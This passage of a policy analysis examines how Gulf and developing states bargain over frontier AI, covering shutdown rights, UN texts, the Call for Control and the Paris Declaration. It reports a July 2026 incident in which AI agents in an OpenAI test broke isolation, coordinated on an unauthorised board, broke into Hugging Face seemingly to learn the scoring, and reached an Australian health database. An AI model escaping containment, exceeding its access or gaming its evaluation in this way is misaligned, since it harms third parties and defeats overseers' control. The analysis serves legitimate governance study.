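A shutdown right would let the Emirates delay a determined company but not stop it. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so OpenAI could resume in Texas if it had spare chips there. If the Emirates hosted a fifth of a developer's compute and switched it all off, a developer whose capacity was growing at the world rate would be back to its previous total in about ten weeks. That delay could be valuable in an emergency.

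Before construction, a developer can take its project to Riyadh or Doha if Abu Dhabi asks for too much. Afterwards it has billions of dollars tied up in buildings and power lines, so the host can ask for more. Economists call this shift an obsolescing bargain, and companies know to protect themselves with contracts that limit later changes. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar would do better to adopt the same rule before the next round of building. They are rivals for these projects, so each would have to trust the others not to quietly offer easier terms.

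Developers would also reasonably fear giving a monarchy an off switch. A ruler could threaten to use it because a chatbot criticised the royal family, or during a dispute over oil. Developers would find it easier to accept a narrower right, such as one that applied only after independent experts found that a model was resisting its operators' control.

Washington would still have to agree, and it can withhold chips from a host that makes unwelcome demands. Some members of Congress want tighter controls regardless. American ownership of G42 would give the US government more oversight of the company that is supposed to run the Abu Dhabi sites. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise, so the two governments have a reason to talk again within months. The Emirates could propose inspections then, but it would also be asking Washington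 to extend the approval.

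## What these states ask for together, before and after the AI incidents of 2026

A government that bargains alone for chips may ask for something else when it acts with others, because they share the risk of annoying Washington or Beijing. Governments do most of this joint work at the UN. This section compares what states asked for before and after July 2026, when AI agents escaped from a company's test and attacked another company.

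### The baseline

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity building. China proposed it, and 143 countries, nearly three quarters of the UN's members, co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages help for developing countries with skills, infrastructure and research. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which suits China because it faces American chip controls. It does not call on frontier developers to test, disclose or slow anything because of catastrophic risk.

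Governments could have drawn on stronger language in the resolution that the United States had put forward four months earlier. It encouraged people to identify and reduce an AI system's risks before deploying it, though for the sake of human rights and development rather than to prevent a catastrophe. Neither resolution is binding, and both leave out military AI.

The AI section of the Global Digital Compact, which members adopted that September, promised an international scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. It also asked the Secretary-General for ways to pay for capacity building, and that request led to the proposal for a Global Fund for AI. The panel and the dialogue are inclusion measures, since they give every country a place in discussions that a few rich ones used to hold among themselves.

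Resolution 79/325, from August 2025, set the rules for the panel and the dialogue. The panel's 40 experts may describe the evidence but not tell governments what to do. The dialogue meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its agenda includes safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source models and gaps in capacity.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva dialogue in July 2026. It ended with a co-chairs' summary that no government had to sign, so the meeting is evidence of what states say but not of what they would sign. The South Centre made seven requests there, none of them for restraint. They are the clearest joint statement of what developing countries wanted.

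These UN texts probably understate how much some governments worried about AI. The General Assembly adopted all of them without a vote, which means the United States and China could accept every line. A government that wanted outside inspectors at frontier developers would have known it could not get that demand into a consensus text, and might not have tried.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse, because diplomats had heard the warning ten months before the break-in, although they did not yet have an example. At a Security Council open debate on AI in September 2025, Yoshua Bengio listed loss of human control among the risks, along with biological weapons and concentrated power, according to the United Nations summary. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called AI a "double-edged sword" at the same meeting.

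### The break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and got into its systems. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

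The UN's new scientific panel described the episode in a brief on AI agents as the General Assembly opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics, which meant that an American company's loss of control over its AI had harmed Australia.

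Incidents like these could push a government towards restraint by raising its estimate of the danger. Suppose it had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and thought that pressure from a coalition could remove a tenth of that. On the invented figures used earlier, a catastrophe costs 50 years of GDP and access is worth 10% of a year's GDP. The coalition's success would then be worth 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, or 5% of a year's GDP, which is half the value of access. If the break-in persuades the government that the chance is 3%, and the coalition could still remove a tenth of it, success is worth 15% and the government should prefer it to access.

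But an incident can also make access more valuable. If AI agents can break into a technology company, a hospital in Nairobi needs better defences, and the best defensive tools may run on frontier models. If that raised the value of access from 10% to 16% of GDP, the government would choose access again. India responded to Claude Mythos Preview by looking for a way to get the model and then starting to scan its own software with other models, which suggests that this effect is real.

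### More speeches about AI

The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements delegations made to the General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, while five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. The UN's summary listed "control, accountability and equitable access" as the main themes.

The rise is enormous, but it is weak evidence of the break-in's effect. The comparison goes back four years to September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so much of the increase must have come before the break-in. Every mention also counts equally, so a president who asks for a data centre adds as much to the total as one who asks for a pause.

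India's statements are the easiest to compare over time.

| When | Where | What India asked for | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Security Council | Standards that address risks and build trust; benefits for everyone | Access; the risks are unspecified |
| By early September 2026 | Priorities for the General Assembly | An inclusive framework led by member states; "democratising AI resources" | Inclusion and access |
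| 22 September 2026 | Meeting of Global South countries | No new divides; a hearing for the Global South's concerns | Inclusion and access |
| 26 September 2026 | General Assembly | Each nation's right to shape its own AI; care about misuse and bias | Inclusion and local harm |
| September 2026 | Remarks at the UN on shipping | Global rules and transparency for AI at sea | Local harm |
| November 2026 | Remarks at the UN on war | Human oversight of AI in armed conflict | Local harm |

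India's September 2025 statement, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'* (George, 2025), repeats Modi's call for standards that address risks. A year later, the incidents of 2026 had given India an obvious risk to cite, but its requests had hardly changed. The Permanent Mission of India's *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA* sums up the government's approach in the acronym MANAV, which stands for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive, and valid and legitimate. In the paper's paragraph on AI, India asks for local innovation in the Global South and for "primacy of Member States". It also plans to seek transparency, equity and inclusivity at the New York dialogue in 2027.

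India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, put national choice first in his General Assembly address, defending "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", according to Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). He said AI had promised hope but had become a source of anxiety about bias and a loss of mutual respect. That right would protect India from rules written by others, but it would also make it harder for India to impose rules on American and Chinese developers.

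India does ask for limits when AI is part of a weapon. In Open Magazine's *AI Can Protect Ships—and Target Them* (2026), Jaishankar warns that increasingly autonomous systems at sea could make it harder to hold anyone accountable and speed up escalation. Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that India called for human oversight two months later. These requests matter because escalation could end in mass death. But they would bind navies and armies, and OpenAI could comply with all of them without changing how it trains or tests a model.

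Brazil's language changed more than India's. Lula's earlier complaints were mostly about who owned AI and who profited from it, but at the UN in September he spoke of "a race with no ethical boundaries". That is a complaint about how the companies behave, and people who fear loss of control make it too. But the phrase only describes a problem, and someone who objects to a race could ask for the companies to slow down or for a chance to compete.

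On 16 July 2026, Brazil and 28 other countries, ten of them African, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brazil's decision to sign fits the request for a place.

Pakistan came closest to asking for both lower risk and access when it backed pacing on the condition that pacing not become gatekeeping. It also had a seat on the Security Council, which took up the subject the day after Jaishankar met his Global South colleagues.

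### The Security Council on 23 September

France held the Council's presidency that month and used it to call a meeting of ministers on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI spreads expertise that people could use in cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

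Almost none of the countries with the most leverage had a vote at the meeting. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were not members of the Security Council in 2026, while Bahrain, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Liberia and Somalia were. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Kratsios, the White House adviser, repeated the position he had taken in New Delhi, telling the meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

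The most specific requests came from three people who did not represent governments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could keep them safe and under control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a system for states to assess what frontier models can do.

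Amodei's last proposal matters most for countries without frontier developers. That spring Anthropic had chosen which governments could use Mythos, and now its chief executive was suggesting that states should be able to evaluate such models. An executive's speech, like a minister's, is easy to make without acting on it, but a government that wanted independent testing could now quote Amodei when asking for it.

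### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days before the Council met, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint appeal with 20 other leaders. In a clear reference to the summer's events, the leaders write that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They also write that scientists and executives fear AI development could outpace the ability to manage it.

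The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three numbered requests.

| What the leaders call for | From whom | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment | Companies | Restraint |
| Independent evaluation, with enough access to assess the risks | Companies | Restraint |
| Common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents | Governments and regional bodies | Restraint |
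| Scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation for every region | Governments and regional bodies | Access |
| An international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds | UN members, which should "explore" it | Restraint and inclusion |

This is a firmer demand for restraint than anything in the BRICS texts or the New Delhi Declaration, but it falls short of calling for a slowdown. Crossing a capability threshold would lead to a meeting rather than a halt. The leaders ask companies to make tests mandatory, which only governments can do, and they don't promise to pass the laws themselves. Støre went further in the Finnish press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control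 of them, but the numbered requests include no limit on pace.

Testing before deployment is also an awkward response to the break-in, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. More tests of dangerous models could mean more chances to escape, unless the evaluators also agree on how to contain the models. The Call leaves containment to the standards it wants governments to write.

### Oversight without a wider gap

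The leaders say they must strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This wording is close to what Pakistan asked for and probably made the text easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

The clause limits the methods without bundling access with restraint, since nobody has to provide access to get restraint. If Washington cited the Call to justify a new quota on chips, President William Ruto of Kenya could reply that he had not signed on to one. The leaders request access only to expertise and evaluation, not to chips or money. A country would need that kind of access to check a developer's claims for itself.

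The effect of restraint on the gap depends on the form it takes. A quota on chips for Africa widens the gap. A pause in training more powerful models could narrow it by giving developers behind the frontier time to catch up, although a Kenyan clinic would also wait longer for a better model. Independent tests should not change the gap unless only the richest developers can afford them. A government that fears gatekeeping therefore has little reason to oppose the tests in the Call. It has somewhat more reason to worry about the institution, whose members would decide what counts as a dangerous capability.

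### Who signed the Call

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission were on the list at launch. Finland supplied two of them, its president and its prime minister. The countries were:

- In Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain.
- In Africa: Kenya and South Africa.
- In the Gulf: Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.
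- Elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Singapore and Türkiye.

A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were not on the launch list, and neither were 52 of Africa's 54 UN members. Their absence on the first day proves little, because France, Britain and Japan were missing too, and France was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the same subject. But the Call stayed open, and Stubb and Støre publicly encouraged others to join, so any government could then sign without an invitation. India can't have overlooked it, since Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) covered it within two days, and Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reported it alongside Jaishankar's request that the Global South be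 heard.

India might hesitate, judging by its other commitments. An institution that meets when a model crosses a threshold could one day meet about an Indian model, which is hard to reconcile with each nation's right to shape its own AI. India had also told Washington in February that it rejected a "paralysis of fear". Brazil had fewer such commitments, and its president was already complaining about a race, so its absence is harder to explain.

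South Africa and the Emirates, both BRICS members, accepted the group's New Delhi declaration about a week before the Call came out. The declaration places no restraint on frontier development. Evidently some members would accept more restraint than the group could agree on.

Foreign ministers signed for the two Gulf states, and presidents signed for Kenya and South Africa. The Emirati minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also deputy prime minister and a member of the ruling family, so he seems unlikely to have acted alone. His signature may be the most significant on the list, because the Emirates could make independent evaluation a condition of using its Stargate site. The Netherlands, which also signed, has leverage through its chip-making machines. None of the leaders offered to use such leverage, and the text sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

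### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a longer text in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. They include both the company whose agents broke out in July and the company those agents broke into. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. The French presidency, which hosted the signing, titled the text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

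The signatories explicitly name loss of control as a risk, along with misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers among them promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting a model down "including during training and internal use". That wording covers what happened in July, which a rule limited to released models would not have covered.

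In other passages, governments commit to providing secure channels through which employees can report dangers without losing their jobs. Governments and companies also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a common format and to share information about serious incidents.

The passage on legal responsibility could be the most useful to a country like Sierra Leone. So far the signatories have only recognised that the law needs to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses a border. Sierra Leone has no data centre that OpenAI needs and few customers to withhold. If it could sue for damage in a court that OpenAI had to obey, the company would have a financial reason to be careful, regardless of Sierra Leone's bargaining power.

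Much of the text leaves the companies room to avoid doing more. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements, so a developer that already lets in two evaluators of its own choosing could argue that it has complied. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak. The Seoul commitments of 2024 support that complaint, since developers made promises there too and then built the systems that escaped in 2026.

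The Paris signatories say less about access. They want advanced AI to be "widely available to all" and evaluation methods to reach more regions through the international network of safety institutes. The companies also acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing an open model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but say they want to preserve the benefits of open models. Developing countries that rely on those models would welcome that.

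Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call but not the Paris declaration. Germany, Spain and Australia didn't sign in Paris either, so this isn't evidence that African and Gulf governments in particular had lost interest. The declaration refers to discussions held that day, and governments that weren't taking part had less chance to sign it than they had with the Call. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed neither.

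### Which governments moved

It helps to compare these signatures with those on the Bletchley Declaration, which asked much less of developers.

| State | Bletchley (November 2023) | Call for Control, at launch (September 2026) | Paris (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | No | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | No | No |
| Rwanda | Yes | No | No |
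| South Africa | No | Yes | No |
| Sierra Leone | No | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | No |
| Bahrain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar | No | No | No |

Demands for both access and restraint grew, but the new demands for restraint came from a few governments. Bahrain, South Africa and Sierra Leone, which had not signed at Bletchley, endorsed limits on frontier developers after the break-in. Kenya and the Emirates went from a general warning to specific requests. Five of the seven African, Gulf and other states here that signed at Bletchley had not signed the Call when it appeared, including the two most populous. None of these states stopped asking for access. South Africa's president was courting investors in California two months after he signed the Call.

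The break-in doesn't fully explain even these changes. In the weeks before the Call, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for slower progress, and Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. The Call also depended on two Nordic governments writing a text and telephoning other capitals. Kenya might have signed the same text in 2025 if somebody had drafted it. If so, Kenya signed more because a text now existed than because its opinion of AI had changed over the summer.

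Countries with experience of testing AI models seem more likely to support restraint. Nine countries and the European Union founded the international network of AI safety institutes. Seven of the nine (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and Singapore) signed the Call at launch or the Paris Declaration, while South Korea and the United States did not. Of the UN's other 184 members, only 17 (about 9%) signed either text.

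This is consistent with access to testing leading governments to ask for restraint. But the causation could run the other way, because a government that already worried about AI had more reason to set up an institute. Most of the founders are also rich allies that tend to sign the same documents. South Africa, Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed without having been founders, so an institute is not a requirement.

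A signatory would provide stronger evidence by putting the Call's words into a contract or a law. Kenya is already drafting duties for developers and could add independent evaluation to them. The Emirates made new agreements with OpenAI in November, two months after its foreign minister asked companies to let qualified evaluators in. There is no public sign that it asked OpenAI to let evaluators in.

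The UN has continued its work on access amid alarm over the AI incidents. The scientific panel that described the break-in in September published a report on capacity building in November. Governments will meet again at the New York dialogue in 2027, where India plans to argue for spreading AI resources more widely. Kenya and South Africa could ask there for the tests they endorsed in September, with both the United States and China present.

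## What developer states offer, and what it buys

A developer state that wants to keep its companies free of limits only has to satisfy enough of the countries asking for limits that the rest have little influence. The United States and China both have plenty to offer, and many governments want it. Brookings reports that the consultations before the Geneva dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

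### Buying six states out of twenty

In the earlier invented example, developers ignore any coalition of fewer than 15 states. Suppose 20 states demand a one-year halt to training more powerful models. The halt would cost Washington $40 billion, while supplying chips to one state would cost it $500 million.

| States that take the chips and leave | States still demanding a halt | Result | Total cost to Washington ($ billion, invented) |
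|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Halt | 40 |
| 5 | 15 | Halt | 42.5 |
| 6 | 14 | No halt | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | No halt | 10 |

The sixth package saves Washington $39.5 billion. The 14 states that held firm get neither the chips nor the halt.

A state that knew it would be the sixth to leave would refuse the chips, because on the earlier figures success is worth 25% of a year's GDP to each state and access only 10%. But a state that decides in private does not know how many others will leave. Its departure breaks the coalition only if exactly 14 of the other 19 stay, so it gains by taking the chips if it thinks the chance of that is below 40% (10 ÷ 25). If the others decide independently and are all equally likely to stay, the chance is never above about 20%, so all 20 states take the chips. This is the same free-rider problem as before, except that states now also get chips for leaving.

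Real states do not count equally. If a coalition's strength came from its market, losing India might be enough to sink it.

A coalition is harder to split if it asks for less. If the 20 states wanted only outside tests, agreeing would cost Washington $2 billion and splitting them would cost $3 billion, so Washington would do better to agree. This assumes that the chips cost Washington something, because if the buyers pay full price, Washington can split the coalition at a profit.

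### The American offer

The main US offer to countries outside the Gulf is an export programme that President Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies assemble packages that include hardware, data, models, security and applications, and American diplomats present the chosen packages to foreign governments as a "menu". The companies also get faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

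Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages on 16 November, so it is too early to know what foreign buyers will receive. The companies can ask for loans, guarantees or insurance, but being chosen does not mean they will get any of these (EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026)).

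*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, June 2026) urged the administration to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy and not just to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If most of the deals would happen anyway, the programme earns Washington little loyalty, and a buyer could ask for safety tests without much fear of losing the sale, unless Washington blocked it.

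One of the programme's stated aims is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, according to the International Trade Administration's notice, and in practice that mostly means China. A ministry that buys a whole American package will also find it expensive to switch later, although since 30 November companies have been able to apply to sell parts separately.

Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that India joined in February, grew to 24 partners in June, when ten joined at a summit in Washington. Thirty-four countries also signed a joint statement with the United States that favours a "pro-growth" approach to AI. The planned funding is modest. Brookings describes plans for three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total, for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, which would start as a pilot in Panama's ports.

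Brookings also held a private discussion of these initiatives in July. Several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap, and many of its members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. Washington had just cut foreigners off from Fable 5, which showed that it could take such access away.

The United States also makes threats. The November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file certain reports. Amazon could therefore send chips to its own data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian rival would need one. Countries that tolerate evasion of the rule may face import restrictions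 or tighter controls on the chips they can buy.

Washington does not offer other countries a share in making the rules. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the administration thinks global governance slows innovation and gives China a way to gain influence. It would rather set standards by getting other countries to adopt American technology. At the Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". A partner that asked this administration for restraint would first have to convince it that AI poses risks that call for restraint.

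### The Chinese offer

China has delivered most through open-weight models. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that programmers use to reach many companies' models. These figures cover programmers rather than health ministries, and they don't show which countries the programmers work in. But a ministry in Dakar can download the same models without joining anything or asking the Chinese government for permission.

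The official promises are smaller. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Shared among roughly 130 countries, that is fewer than eight people per country per year. He also promised to set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and to provide a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The warning system could save many lives, but it is unrelated to how DeepSeek trains its models.

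China's other offer is membership of the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its 29 founders include Brazil, Pakistan, Indonesia, Russia and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Togo, signed at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)), bringing the total to 37.

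Participants in the Brookings discussion called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also thought that few African states had taken part, which is hard to reconcile with the ten African founders in AsiaOne's report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that every nation needs a seat at the table (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). WAICO gives its members a seat, but it promotes cooperation and does not make rules, as Schoemaker (2026) points out in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*.

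China asks mainly for political support. In Shanghai, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Beijing describes American chip controls. Some guests also wanted governments to regulate lightly. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

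### Does either offer include safety terms?

Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists the American programme's selection criteria, which include export controls, who will use the technology, cybersecurity and "other risk mitigation considerations". That last phrase could cover loss of control, but it appears under national security, next to rules meant to keep technology away from rivals. None of the listed criteria gives a buyer the right to see how a developer tested its model.

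Washington could also offer valuable information from safety tests of AI models. A US government centre has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Under an executive order from June 2026, developers can also voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. A partner country could ask for the results of any safety tests. Washington would give up much less by sharing a summary than by agreeing to a halt, although officials would probably want to remove details that could help an attacker.

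Xi said more about safety than Kratsios. He called for early-warning and emergency-response systems and for AI that is "always under human control". *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a "safe" direction for AI among WAICO's aims but does not mention any duty to test models or report incidents. Brazil and Pakistan, as founders, could cite Xi's words to ask for incident reports from Chinese developers. Without such terms, an offer built on open models may even increase AI risk.

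### China's export controls

China may also offer foreigners less access to its AI. From June 2026 its officials held private talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to their best models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that officials wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups.

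On 16 October China's commerce ministry published a draft that would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

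A Kenyan hospital could therefore keep using a Chinese model it had already downloaded. If Kenya's government wanted a Chinese company to install a restricted model in a data centre in Nairobi, the company might need a licence from Beijing. Using the same model over the internet would not require the licence, but Kenya would depend on a service that the company or the Chinese government could cut off.

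The ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, and a licensing office could in principle refuse to export a model that had failed safety tests. But these controls apply when technology leaves China, so a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it at home.

### What rivalry is worth

A country can get more for its support when Washington and Beijing compete for it. Suppose that support is worth $4 billion to Washington and $3 billion to Beijing. If Washington is the only bidder, $500 million in chips may be enough. Once Beijing also bids, Washington has to offer about $3 billion. The country could then ask for the $500 million in chips plus outside tests of American models. If the tests cost Washington $2 billion, the total would be $2.5 billion, which is still less than $3 billion.

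The country could also take the whole $3 billion in chips and leave the tests to others, and a better offer does not remove that temptation. Rivalry between developer states also makes a long halt harder to win, because each fears that the other would catch up.

Incident reports would be a more realistic request. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents, so a partner country could ask for copies of those reports.

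Kazakhstan has come closest to accepting both offers while also asking for safety. It joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, then signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. Germany and the Netherlands also signed the Call three months after joining Pax Silica, and the European Commission signed it after the EU had joined. Membership of an American partnership evidently does not stop a government from asking for mandatory tests. But Pax Silica gave these members little to lose, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether a large offer of chips would stop them from asking.

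Kazakhstan asked for tests in a public appeal, but there is no sign that it made them a condition of joining either group. The announced terms of the Emirati, Qatari, Indian, Kenyan and Rwandan deals include no right to test models or receive incident reports. The European Union has come closer to bargaining for such terms, since Anthropic offered it access to Mythos after talks. The EU had a large market and a law requiring developers to evaluate their models, so the offer may owe more to regulation than to competition from China.

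India is also hedging against heavy reliance on American technology, according to Just Security, now that Washington has moved away from predictable export rules. So far it has done this mostly by building its own infrastructure and models.

Rivalry helps countries least when neither side much wants them. Schoemaker argues that clubs like Pax Silica and WAICO can work for states with something to trade, while others wait for computing power and standards on terms they cannot set. Uruguay's representative, speaking at the UN in July for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, similarly said that the next divide would be about "the capacity to shape technology".

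### The UN fund

A fund that paid for countries' access without asking them to choose sides would make them harder to buy off. In the example, an offer of chips is worth 10% of a year's GDP. If a UN fund had already given each state access worth 6%, the same chips might add only 4%. A state would then stay in the coalition if it saw more than a 16% chance (4 ÷ 25) that leaving would break the coalition, rather than 40% (10 ÷ 25). Since that chance can reach about 20% even when the other states decide independently, some coalitions that would have collapsed could now hold.

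The proposed Global Fund for AI is far too small to have that effect. Its target of $3 billion is about what the five biggest American spenders are expected to invest every day and a half in 2026. Even if the UN spent all of it in Africa, it would come to less than 0.1% of the continent's annual GDP. Split equally among the 118 countries that the UN found were not part of any of the seven AI initiatives, it would give each about $25 million.

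By September 2026, the UN also had nominations for capacity-building centres in more than 20 countries, but Schoemaker still described the fund as "proposed", seven months after Guterres called for it in New Delhi. A new Secretary-General takes over on 1 January 2027, and governments will review the Global Digital Compact later that year. Schoemaker warns that they could review only the compact's own paragraphs, which would leave out most of the arrangements through which the United States and China now offer access.

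## Two treaties in which developing countries bargained over a risky technology

In the 1990s most developing countries demanded a right to refuse genetically modified organisms, and they won it despite opposition from some of the world's biggest crop exporters. A few years earlier, India and China had stayed out of the ozone treaty until rich countries agreed to pay for replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* bases its claim about multilateral experience mostly on climate and drug patents, but these two treaties are closer to AI because both set binding rules for a technology that could do harm across borders.

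### Who wanted what at Cartagena

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety grew out of the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which required its members only to consider whether they needed such a treaty. Developing countries pushed for one against significant opposition from rich countries, according to *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000), a daily record of the final talks by the research institute IISD. Most developing countries had no experience with modern biotechnology. They feared that without a treaty they would have no protection from irresponsible companies (Enright, *United States*, a chapter on the American position).

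The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, and governments adopted the protocol in Montreal eleven months later. By then they had formed five negotiating groups. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a history of the negotiations by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, defines the Like-Minded Group as China and the Group of 77 developing countries, except Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Those three joined Australia, Canada and the United States in the Miami Group of exporters.

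The campaign group GRAIN counted 130 countries in the Like-Minded Group. Ethiopia spoke for the group, and African governments wanted stricter rules than the European Union did, according to SourceWatch's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*. African governments also did much of the early drafting. Their version of the preamble cited the precautionary principle and the limited ability of poor countries to cope with the risks. It was one of three versions that negotiators kept in full in 1997, and the final text includes both points.

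| Dispute | Like-Minded Group | Miami Group | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | A rule importers could use, and not only a mention in the preamble | Mentions in the preamble, objective and an annex were enough | Importers may act without scientific certainty |
| Grain for food, feed or processing | The protocol must cover it | A workable procedure that relied more on national law | Covered, but under a lighter procedure |
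| Medicines for people | Include them | They generally do not harm biodiversity | Exempt if another international body or agreement deals with them |

Developing countries won the argument over precaution with support from the EU, the Central and Eastern European countries, and a group including Japan, Norway and Switzerland. This left the Miami Group of exporters isolated and opposed by some of its richest customers.

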